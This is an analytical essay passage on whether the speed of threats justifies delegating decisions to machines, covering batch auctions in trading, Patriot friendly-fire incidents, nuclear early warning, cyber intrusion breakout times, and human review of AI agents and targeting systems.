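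Even 100 milliseconds leaves no time for human approval, because people take longer than that to react. If an approver takes a minute longer than a rival's computer, the batch would have to last ten minutes for the delay to matter in only one case out of ten. Budish and colleagues don't intend batches like that. They expect trading firms to keep using algorithms and think ordinary investors might not notice the change.

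Batching does give firms time for automatic checks. Budish and colleagues point out that checking for errors takes time, so firms in a race gain by skipping it. In continuous trading, a firm that spent one millisecond on a check would lose almost every race. With a 100-millisecond batch, that delay would matter about 1% of the time.

### What Taiwan's experience shows

Until March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange that traded mainly in batches, one every five seconds. It then switched to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared its 100 largest shares with similar Korean ones before and after the switch. Market makers' losses from trading at out-of-date prices rose by 36.4%, as the theory predicts. That is fairly close to the London result, where races accounted for about a third of such losses. But the part of the spread that covers market makers' other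 costs and profits fell by 10.9%, so investors' trading costs rose by only 5.1%. In the least-traded shares, the two effects cancelled out. Some measures of how quickly prices reflected information improved, and others got worse.

The trading firm Citadel Securities, which has a commercial interest in these rules, studied the same switch and favoured continuous trading. Its *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled and that short-term volatility fell by 18%. Volatility in Taiwan itself fell by only about 5.5%, and the rest of the 18% comes from assuming that it would otherwise have risen as it did in Hong Kong. Citadel Securities also estimated the change in spreads from volatility, whereas Indriawan and colleagues estimated spreads from the orders left over after each auction.

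A third study of the switch, which Aldridge summarises, found that trading in small and medium-sized companies became easier and their share prices more efficient. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. All three studies have to separate the effects of the switch from those of the COVID-19 pandemic, which started in the same month.

The finding on market makers' losses matters most here because it supports the claim that continuous trading rewards speed. It is still unclear whether batching is better for investors overall. Taiwan's batches were fifty times as long as the tenth of a second proposed in 2015, so batches that short would probably have smaller drawbacks.

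### Speed bumps

An exchange can instead keep continuous trading and add a *speed bump*, a deliberate delay before it processes a message. If the delay is the same for everyone, it doesn't change who is first. An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would take a quote but lets cancellations through at once, which gives the market maker a head start.

*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) tested asymmetric and symmetric speed bumps in a laboratory market where participants could pay for faster technology. Asymmetric speed bumps reduced this spending by only 20% on average, and symmetric ones did not reduce it. One likely reason for the modest effect is that snipers still have to beat one another whenever a market maker cancels too late.

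Speed bumps have had mixed results on real exchanges. The European derivatives exchange Eurex introduced an asymmetric speed bump in 2019, and Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, found that it made French share options easier to trade and protected market makers from sniping. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* found that longer delays on the betting exchange Betfair were associated with narrower spreads and more betting. But Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that a speed bump on the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha raised the profits of fast market makers there at the expense of other market makers and the market as a whole. The consultancy Greenwich reports that Canada's market regulator found no increase in market-wide costs. TSX Alpha also had unusual fees and minimum order sizes, which make it hard to isolate the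 effect of the delay.

### Objections from exchanges and trading firms

The London data show that latency arbitrage is widespread, although the head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders called the idea "a myth" in 2016. The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that it would have had at most about four apparent races a day if messages had arrived at random.

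Defenders of fast trading have a better case when they point to its benefits. Baldauf and Mollner (2019) favour such delays in *Asymmetric speed bumps*, but they say that most of the evidence links faster trading with narrower spreads. Budish and colleagues accept that spreads may be narrower than before electronic trading, but argue that they are still wider than necessary because market makers have to charge for being sniped. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

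Another objection is that batching makes everyone wait. No trade can take place between auctions, so no new price can form. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) identifies forced waiting and uncertainty about whether an order will go through as the main drawbacks of batch auctions. In a simulation that Aldridge reports there, traders' total benefit was 52% higher on a continuous exchange. How much the wait matters depends on the interval between auctions. The average wait is half the interval, so with a 100-millisecond interval it is 50 milliseconds. No human investor would notice that, but it might well matter to a program that trades the same asset on several exchanges.

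Exchanges have their own financial reasons to resist switching to batches. Races produce trades, and Indriawan and colleagues note that an exchange's income depends on how much trading it attracts. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections and data, a subject of Budish's later work that a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets* summarises. An exchange that switched alone would risk both sources of income, so exchanges face a version of the problem that traps trading firms. This helps explain why, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) observes, major exchanges have not adopted the proposal.

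Batch auctions have grown in Europe but have not replaced continuous trading. ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, reports that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025, while closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and trading directly with investment firms grew. The investor group Better Finance (2026) cites ESMA figures showing that continuous trading on the main regulated markets fell from about 35% of turnover to 27%. Some investors are therefore moving away from the markets where speed races happen, though no rule requires it. Batch auctions still depend on continuous markets, however. In an earlier ESMA review, which Aldridge cites, 99.9% of the orders in European batch auctions took their price from another market.

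### When supervision is too slow

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. According to research that Aldridge cites, high-frequency traders made the crash worse as offers to buy and sell disappeared, though they did not start it. Budish and colleagues add that exchange computers fell behind with orders and put wrong times on some of them, which could have misled anyone trying to follow events. An automatic safeguard in the Chicago futures market halted trading for five seconds, and prices there began to recover soon after it resumed. The pause was far too short for anyone to find out what had gone wrong, but it gave other traders a chance to send new orders.

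Matching orders in batches every tenth of a second may be enough to end a race over microseconds, but preventing a crash seems to take batches of at least a minute. In *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan took orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches instead. One-second batches gave nearly the same trades and prices, so they might not have helped much in a crash, while one-minute batches made crashes much less severe. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) argues that batching would do little for stability unless the market cleared only about once an hour.

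For this reason, people control fast trading mostly through decisions they make in advance, such as pre-trade limits on what a program may order and circuit breakers that halt the market after a large price move. A halt of several minutes gives people time to investigate and switch off a faulty program before trading resumes.

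## Does missile defence require the machine to decide?

Unlike an exchange, which can change its rules to slow trading, a missile defender can't slow the attack. A human may have only seconds to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile, and a large attack could leave no time. Missile defence is therefore a strong case for letting a machine decide. But an air-defence radar mostly tracks aircraft, many of them friendly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American crew shot down an allied aircraft that the crew would probably have recognised if they had waited a little longer.

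### The timeline of an interception

A short-range ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts under gravity. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its flight on the most efficient path lasts √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the range in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². That gives about three minutes for 150 km, roughly the range of the missiles Iraq fired in 2003, and about six minutes for 600 km. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour.

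The defenders can use only part of this time. The timeline below is for a 150 km missile. The missile's flight time, distance and height come from the same simple physics, but the radar, computer and interceptor times are invented.

| Event | Seconds before impact |
|---|---|
| The enemy launches the missile | 175 |
| The radar starts tracking it, about 70 km away | 70 |
| The computer has classified it and predicted where it will land | 55 |
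| Last moment to fire | 25 |
| The interceptor meets the missile, about 8 km up | 10 |

A human could use the 30 seconds between classification and the last moment to fire, but that time shrinks if the defenders want to destroy the missile higher up, as they did in 2003 because they feared chemical warheads. Intercepting this missile at 15 km instead of 8 km means hitting it 20 seconds before impact, and the interceptor has further to fly. If the interceptor needs 25 seconds, the crew must fire 45 seconds before impact and has only 10 seconds to decide, or two seconds per missile if five arrive together.

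An aircraft leaves much more time. At 250 metres a second, it would take more than four and a half minutes to cover the same 70 km.

People can contribute at other steps too. While the radar detects and classifies an object, they can add what they know from elsewhere, such as which friendly flights are due back. They can also abort the interceptor in flight. But they can't do the tracking or the aiming themselves.

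### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot's two modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system on and off since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (level 5 on the scale of automation). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6). Automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the system.

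Engineers adapted the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to defend against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have intercepted missiles at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley calls the Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning that it is unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using automatic mode.

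That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too quick and complex for a human to control directly. The Army was very confident in the system after the war, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had hit. The Army kept using automatic mode, gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, without effect.

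Defending against Scuds did require fast decisions, but the Army came to trust the system in other situations too. If it had extended that trust cautiously, one step at a time, it would have treated success against ballistic missiles as evidence about ballistic missiles only. It would still not have known whether the system could tell a missile from an aircraft.

### Friendly fire in 2003

On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, coming at them. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically,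 and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

Several failures had to coincide. The Tornado's identification equipment almost certainly had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had little information about the wider air picture. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, based on types from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado met those criteria as it came in to land.

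The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time until the supposed missile would hit and the time left once the symbol appeared. Either way, the crew needed to act in that time only if the symbol had correctly identified an anti-radiation missile that would hit the battery, because a Tornado would have gone on to land.

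The crew couldn't know that waiting was safe, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American investigation found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. But those procedures favoured speed, and the Ministry of Defence found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice spotting false alarms.

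Shortly afterwards, a Patriot battery targeted an American F-16. This time the aircraft fired first and destroyed the battery's radar, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, adds that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile site.

Commanders had meanwhile tried to add a human check by putting the launchers on standby while keeping the batteries in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own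 seeker as it neared the supposed missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight. The officer seemed to have an approval step, but a single order both prepared the launchers and permitted them to fire. In the Tornado case, people did approve the shot, because they trusted the computer's classification.

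### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

The system did very well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and no Iraqi ballistic missile that the Patriots engaged did any damage. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the Patriots did not fire at another six missiles because, given where these would land, there was no need.

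The problem was that missiles were rare. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile that the Patriots engaged. The two mistakes amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, but nearly a fifth of all engagements. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and the Patriots had engaged every one, the same two mistakes would have been 1% of engagements.

The Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. In a heavy attack, each second of checking might let a missile through, and relatively few friendly aircraft would be nearby. In Iraq, checking would usually have done little harm.

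Better information could also have prevented mistakes without slowing anyone down. The Board found that the main electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. It had done so in many earlier exercises too, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between radars. For example, a second radar that detected no missile could have shown that the track that led to White's death was false.

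### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, required them to get specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for this to be practical, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of service. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the batteries needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

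The rule did no harm in 2003, but only because the missile attacks had stopped, so it isn't evidence that people could have approved the earlier nine interceptions in time. The Tornado shootdown is stronger evidence that the Army had overestimated its need for speed, because a short delay would probably have been enough to correct the mistake.

A military could keep automatic firing for ballistic missiles and require human approval for everything else. This would let people decide when they have time to. It would have required approval to fire on the Tornado, although the battery's crew did approve that shot. The rule also relies on the computer to classify targets correctly, so it would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer had classified the false track as a ballistic missile.

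The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. The Army tested a new command post that would move firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team with a fuller picture of the air battle. The Army also had to find out whether this team could decide in time. Hawley reports that friendly fire like that of 2003 was still "all-too-frequent" during the test, partly because the training had gone badly. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley thought they still had too little training and changed jobs too soon to become experts. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

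Hawley still supports automation against a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once. Operators who trust the system too little could then be as dangerous as those who trust it too much, because they would interrupt engagements that the computer should finish.

### The losses over Kuwait in 2026

On March 2, 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, friendly fire destroyed three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

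Later evidence points to a Kuwaiti pilot as the cause of the three US aircraft losses, though many people had suspected Patriot. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, describes a video that appears to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 attacking at close range, probably with a heat-seeking missile. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) also attributes all three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. New Lines Magazine's earlier *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) had leaned towards Patriot as the explanation and took the incident as a warning about automated weapons.

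Nobody has publicly explained why the pilot fired. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that an accidental launch might explain one loss, but not three. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in late September that the reasons for the misidentification were still unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses and gives no cause.

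Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on December 4, 2026, because of what Central Command calls incorrect targeting by another American aircraft. The incident is weak evidence about automated missile defence. If anything, it is a reminder that people misidentify aircraft too. In 1994, two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq and killed 26 people, even though the F-15 pilots had looked at the helicopters first. A fair test of the Patriot would compare its mistakes with those of people facing the same targets, and the 2003 figures don't allow that comparison.

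### Warnings of nuclear attack

Leaders facing a nuclear attack by intercontinental missile have more time than a Patriot crew, but a mistake could kill millions. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack, and he was right. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and he doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with so few.

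Petrov was relying on an idea of how a real war would begin. He could not be sure of it, and the computer had no way to take it into account. Soviet ground radars would have detected real missiles some minutes later, so a short wait could provide better evidence, as it could have for the crew that shot down the Tornado.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the case to examine what might happen if AI took over such warnings. An AI system learns from examples, and there are no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train it on simulations. These may differ from a real attack in ways nobody can check. Missile tests and space launches provide real examples of launches, but a system that reliably recognises a launch may still misjudge what it means.

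The same gap in evidence defeats any plan to delegate authority gradually as a system proves reliable. Years of operation can show that a warning system ignores sunlight, satellites and tests, but not that it recognises a nuclear missile attack, because none has occurred. Every warning of such an attack so far has been false, so any alarm from even a very accurate system would have been false too.

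Horowitz also worries that governments might employ fewer watch officers if they trusted the AI completely, or that automation bias would make a future officer in Petrov's position less willing to doubt it. An enemy or a third party might hack the system or feed it false signals.

The Soviet Union went further towards automatic retaliation with a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would give local commanders the authority to launch and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the comparable American system, a human had to start the process before machines passed on the order.

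Perimeter could have given leaders more time to decide, so it may not be a clear case of speed-driven delegation. Leaders who expect retaliation to follow even if they die have less reason to launch on the first alarm. But Perimeter also created a risk that the system would misidentify an accident or a broken communications line as a nuclear attack.

### Forces that survive a first strike

An interceptor has to reach a missile before it lands, but a country can retaliate afterwards if it still has the means. The missile's speed therefore limits the time for interception, but not necessarily the time for retaliation.

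Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles in silos and no others, and an enemy attack would destroy 95 of them. Its leaders have less than half an hour to choose between launching on a warning that may be false and risking nearly their whole force. If the country also has 100 missiles on submarines that the enemy can't find, 105 would survive the same attack. The leaders could then wait to see whether the warning was true, and spend hours or days deciding how to respond. The enemy's missiles are just as fast, but the country loses far less of its ability to retaliate by waiting. In the earlier model, D(t_H) stays close to 1, so the speed term almost disappears.

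Horowitz concludes that states confident they could retaliate after a first strike have less reason to take risks with automation. This could explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who was in charge of American bombers, wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 because it would carry nuclear weapons. By contrast, Russia has described an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon. Horowitz thinks North Korea or Pakistan may be more tempted by automation because they feel more vulnerable.

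These examples fit the argument but don't test it. Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to measure AI's effect on nuclear stability. Russia already has missile submarines and mobile launchers, so it fits the argument only if what matters is how secure a government feels, which is hard to observe from outside.

AI could also weaken the remedy by making hidden forces easier to find. Drones might follow mobile launchers, and sensor networks might detect submarines as they pass through narrow waters. Horowitz doubts that this will work soon. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved. Tracking submarines would take huge numbers of sensors, better batteries and better underwater communications. But a government that fears losing its hidden forces may feel pressure to launch early, even if the fear is mistaken.

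Faster detection can also give leaders more time to think. If AI cut the time needed to recognise and confirm a launch from eight minutes to three, leaders would gain five minutes and people would still make the decision. This works only if leaders trust the warning system to the right degree. Too much trust could lead them to believe a false alarm, and too little could lead them to ignore a system that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz expects many technologies to go through a period of too much trust, followed by one of too little as early failures put people off.

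The main argument on the other side is that as AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing its leaders or command system before it can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt *launch on warning*, firing before the enemy's missiles land, or give commanders advance permission to launch. People in a hurry also rely more on intuition.

Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, and that such a defeat need not destroy a country's ability to retaliate. The reply is persuasive for a country whose submarines could still receive orders. It is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack meant to win a conventional battle could also cut leaders off from their nuclear weapons, and submarines that can't receive orders don't give leaders more time.

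### Commitments to human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed a broader Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Horowitz suggests adding an agreement on sharing information about autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped prevent incidents at sea.

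A state that already wants its leaders to control nuclear use gives up little by making these promises, which helps explain why rivals could agree on one. The promises are also hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily inspect the software in another country's warning system.

The Patriot also shows that a commitment to human control is weak if it doesn't define control. American air and missile defences had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In practice, it could mean little more than having someone sit at the console. None of the nuclear commitments sets a minimum time for the decision, so a president with five minutes to act on a computer's assessment would still count as a human in control.

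## Is the need for speed real in cyber defence and military targeting?

A defender cannot change an incoming missile's flight time. In cyber defence and in choosing targets for air strikes, where people also say that humans decide too slowly, the time available depends largely on earlier human choices. A hospital that lets every computer on its network connect to every other may have only minutes to stop an intruder. An air force can usually take weeks to decide whether to bomb a bridge, but it has far less time for each decision if its commanders want a thousand strikes by the next day.

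### How quickly intruders spread

Someone who breaks into a company's network often lands on an unimportant machine, such as a receptionist's laptop, and must move to another to reach anything valuable. CrowdStrike (2026), a large security company, defines *breakout time* as the time between first access and the move to another system. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives earlier averages of 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024.

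A good security team could in principle stop the average intruder, but nobody can read an alert, understand it and approve a response in 27 seconds. CrowdStrike's old rule was to detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within 10 and deal with it within 60. The average intruder has moved to other systems well before the 60 minutes are up. According to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026), the company now considers the rule more or less obsolete. It is also moving away from breakout time itself, because its executives think AI agents leave almost no gap to measure.

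One attacker that CrowdStrike traced used AI agents against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. One network's defences blocked an agent's first attempt, but the agent switched tactics 29 seconds later. Within another 17 minutes it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that controls access to the network. A human attacker at a keyboard issues dozens of commands an hour, while an agent issues about 1,500. In July 2026 Amazon recorded an agent completing a whole attack on a decoy system in under 13 minutes.

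These figures support automatic response. In Sinkewicz (2026), *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, the security specialist Yagub Rahimov argues that human-led teams may struggle against coordinated swarms of AI agents, though he sees no reason to panic.

Most of the measurements come from companies that sell protection against what they measure. *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike announced new products against AI-based attacks at the same conference where its chief executive declared breakout time over. The numbers may be accurate, but outsiders can't check them against the underlying records, and a striking number may have a mundane explanation. The security firm Mandiant found that the typical time for one criminal group to hand a break-in over to another fell from more than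 eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes this partly to the first group installing the second group's software in advance, which doesn't require anyone to make decisions faster.

### Hutchins's reply

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects the idea that only AI can stop fast attacks. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) points out that worms were spreading at machine speed long before generative AI. In 2003, the number of computers infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached nearly every vulnerable system within ten minutes.

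At that rate, the number of infected machines would have grown about 130-fold in the minute a defender took to approve a response. Waiting for approval would have been too slow, but so would almost any other reaction. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, which gave people time to decide to install it, and the computers that had it were safe.

Hutchins also argues that breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI need not be the cause. CrowdStrike's average fell from nearly two hours in its 2018 report to 84 minutes in 2022. But the decline since then has been uneven, at 26% in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. AI may have contributed to the 2025 drop, as may the growing use of stolen passwords, which Palmer describes. An intruder who logs in as an employee can skip much of the slow work of breaking in.

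His claim that AI-run attacks are "extremely rare" is less convincing. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), published the same day, reported that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 cases in 30 days. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a critique by a writer who agrees with his advice, adds the case of an amateur in Addis Ababa who used commercial AI tools to breach at least 14 companies. It also objects that he accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times but dismisses its count of AI-enabled attacks from the same press release, and that nobody can inspect his inside knowledge of criminal groups either.

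His main argument still holds, because it would apply even if every attacker used AI. After noticing an intruder, an organisation has to cut off the infected machines and replace the stolen passwords, and often several departments first discuss whether the disruption is acceptable. If this takes 30 minutes and the intruder needs only 29, the response comes too late even if an AI spots the intrusion in a millisecond.

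In September 2026, AI agents carried out most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. Instant detection would have saved about 1% of that time. The volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a night shift would respond faster, but Hutchins says the process can take days in companies too.

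### Defences that need no quick decision

The measures Hutchins recommends work before anyone raises an alarm. Windows can store passwords in a protected area that an intruder on the machine can't read. It can also give each computer a different administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't open them all. *Network separation* divides a network into parts and blocks connections that nobody needs. Two receptionists' laptops, for instance, rarely need to connect to each other.

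Suppose an intruder breaks into one of a company's 1,000 computers at midnight, and the security team arrives at eight. If every machine can reach every other, the intruder may control all 1,000 by then. If the company has divided them into 20 groups of 50, and the barriers between groups hold, the intruder controls at most 50. In the earlier model, D(t_H), the share of value left when a human decides, rises from zero to 0.95, so the speed term nearly vanishes. The gain is smaller if the 50 machines include the company's backups, or if the intruder steals a password that works across the barriers.

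Patching is becoming a weaker defence because attackers can exploit a flaw before companies install the patch. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that of the flaws attackers exploited after someone had published code showing how, they exploited 91% within 48 hours and the quickest within 35 minutes. A cautious company that tests each patch for a week before installing it is exposed for most of that week.

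Coker (2026), in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, reports that Dick O'Brien of the security firm Symantec advises companies to assume that attackers will exploit some flaw and to limit the damage. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, recommends isolating equipment that owners can't patch, which might include an old hospital scanner. Lee works for Cisco, which sells equipment for this, so there are commercial interests behind the case for prevention too. But Goldfarb (2026), in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, largely agrees that layers of ordinary protection still matter most.

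Even if prevention works well, many companies rely on catching intruders after they get in. Hutchins blames executives who find prevention slow, expensive and disruptive. Separating a network takes months and always breaks some software. A company that skips this work saves money every year until an intruder gets in, and then it really does need to respond in minutes.

### Isolating a laptop and shutting down a hospital

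Even a well-separated network needs some quick reactions. Hutchins wants security software to disconnect a machine and lock the user's account immediately when it detects certain clear signs of attack, such as a program copying stored passwords. Standard security software can already do this without generative AI. The argument is that the company can reconnect a laptop in minutes but can't undo a ransom attack on the whole network.

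One can put the rule in numbers. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss avoided by acting at once instead of after a human review, and C the cost of acting needlessly. Acting at once is better on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that needlessly isolating a laptop wastes £50 of an employee's time, and isolating it promptly in a real attack saves £20,000. Automatic isolation then pays if more than about one in 400 alerts is real. Now suppose that needlessly shutting down a hospital's network costs £1 million in cancelled treatment, and a prompt shutdown in a real attack saves £2 million. The shutdown pays only if the alert has more than a one-in-three chance of being real. Few single alerts are that reliable, so someone should look for further evidence first, even though this gives the attacker more time.

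The same action can belong in either category. A computer that controls an operating theatre's ventilation may look like any other on the network, but if it is disconnected by mistake, reconnecting it an hour later may not undo the harm. Alerts also differ in how clearly they indicate an attack. Copying stored passwords is almost always hostile, but an intruder who has logged in with a real employee's password may just look like that employee working late. A person or an AI then has to judge whether the behaviour fits the employee, and the case for automatic action is weaker.

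An attacker who knows the rules could also set off false alarms to make the company disconnect its own staff. A limit on how many machines the software may isolate before a human takes over would contain the damage.

Striking back at the attacker, by contrast, is seldom urgent. Once the defenders have contained the intrusion, they can spend days finding out who was responsible, much as a country with hidden submarines can wait before it retaliates. Attackers also often work through other victims' computers, so a quick counterattack could disable a clinic's server in a third country.

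With *pre-approved containment*, people decide in advance which machines the software may isolate, on what evidence and for how long, and the software then acts alone. Under cautious sequencing, these would be among the first decisions to delegate anyway, because isolating a laptop causes little disruption, is reversible and is easy to check the next morning. Most of the real need for speed in cyber defence is for actions like this.

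### The US Army's board for AI agents

US Army Cyber Command defends the Army's networks and attacks adversaries' networks, so it has as much reason as anyone to worry about fast opponents. In October 2026, humans still reviewed everything its AI agents did. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports a talk in which the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process. Soldiers and civilian staff watch the agents perform routine tasks. A governance board then decides, one task at a time, whether an agent may continue without human intervention.

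The command gives each agent the same work role as a human and trains it for that role. The agents' teams check in with the human teams every day. This is close to the graduated authority that Tomašev and colleagues proposed. An agent that has earned permission to sort log files does not automatically get permission to change a firewall.

Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analyst six months. This doesn't show that human review would come too late, because nothing suggests that the work had to be done in two days. Even with a week of human checking, it would take about a twentieth of the time it took before.

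The example shows that a serious military organisation can adopt agents quickly while keeping review, though not that review is fast enough for every task. A daily check-in is no use against an intruder who needs 29 minutes, and the command presumably also has ordinary automatic defences that act without waiting for approval. It is also too early to know how strict the board will be once it has a long queue of tasks. Columbus suggests also measuring how quickly an organisation can shut down its own agents, which would matter here too.

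### Maven in the Iran war

The United States used AI to choose targets on a far larger scale in its 2026 war against Iran. The Maven Smart System, built around Palantir's software, combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence, and recommends targets ranked by priority. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that Anthropic's Claude provided an additional reasoning layer. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI had cut some steps from hours or days to seconds.

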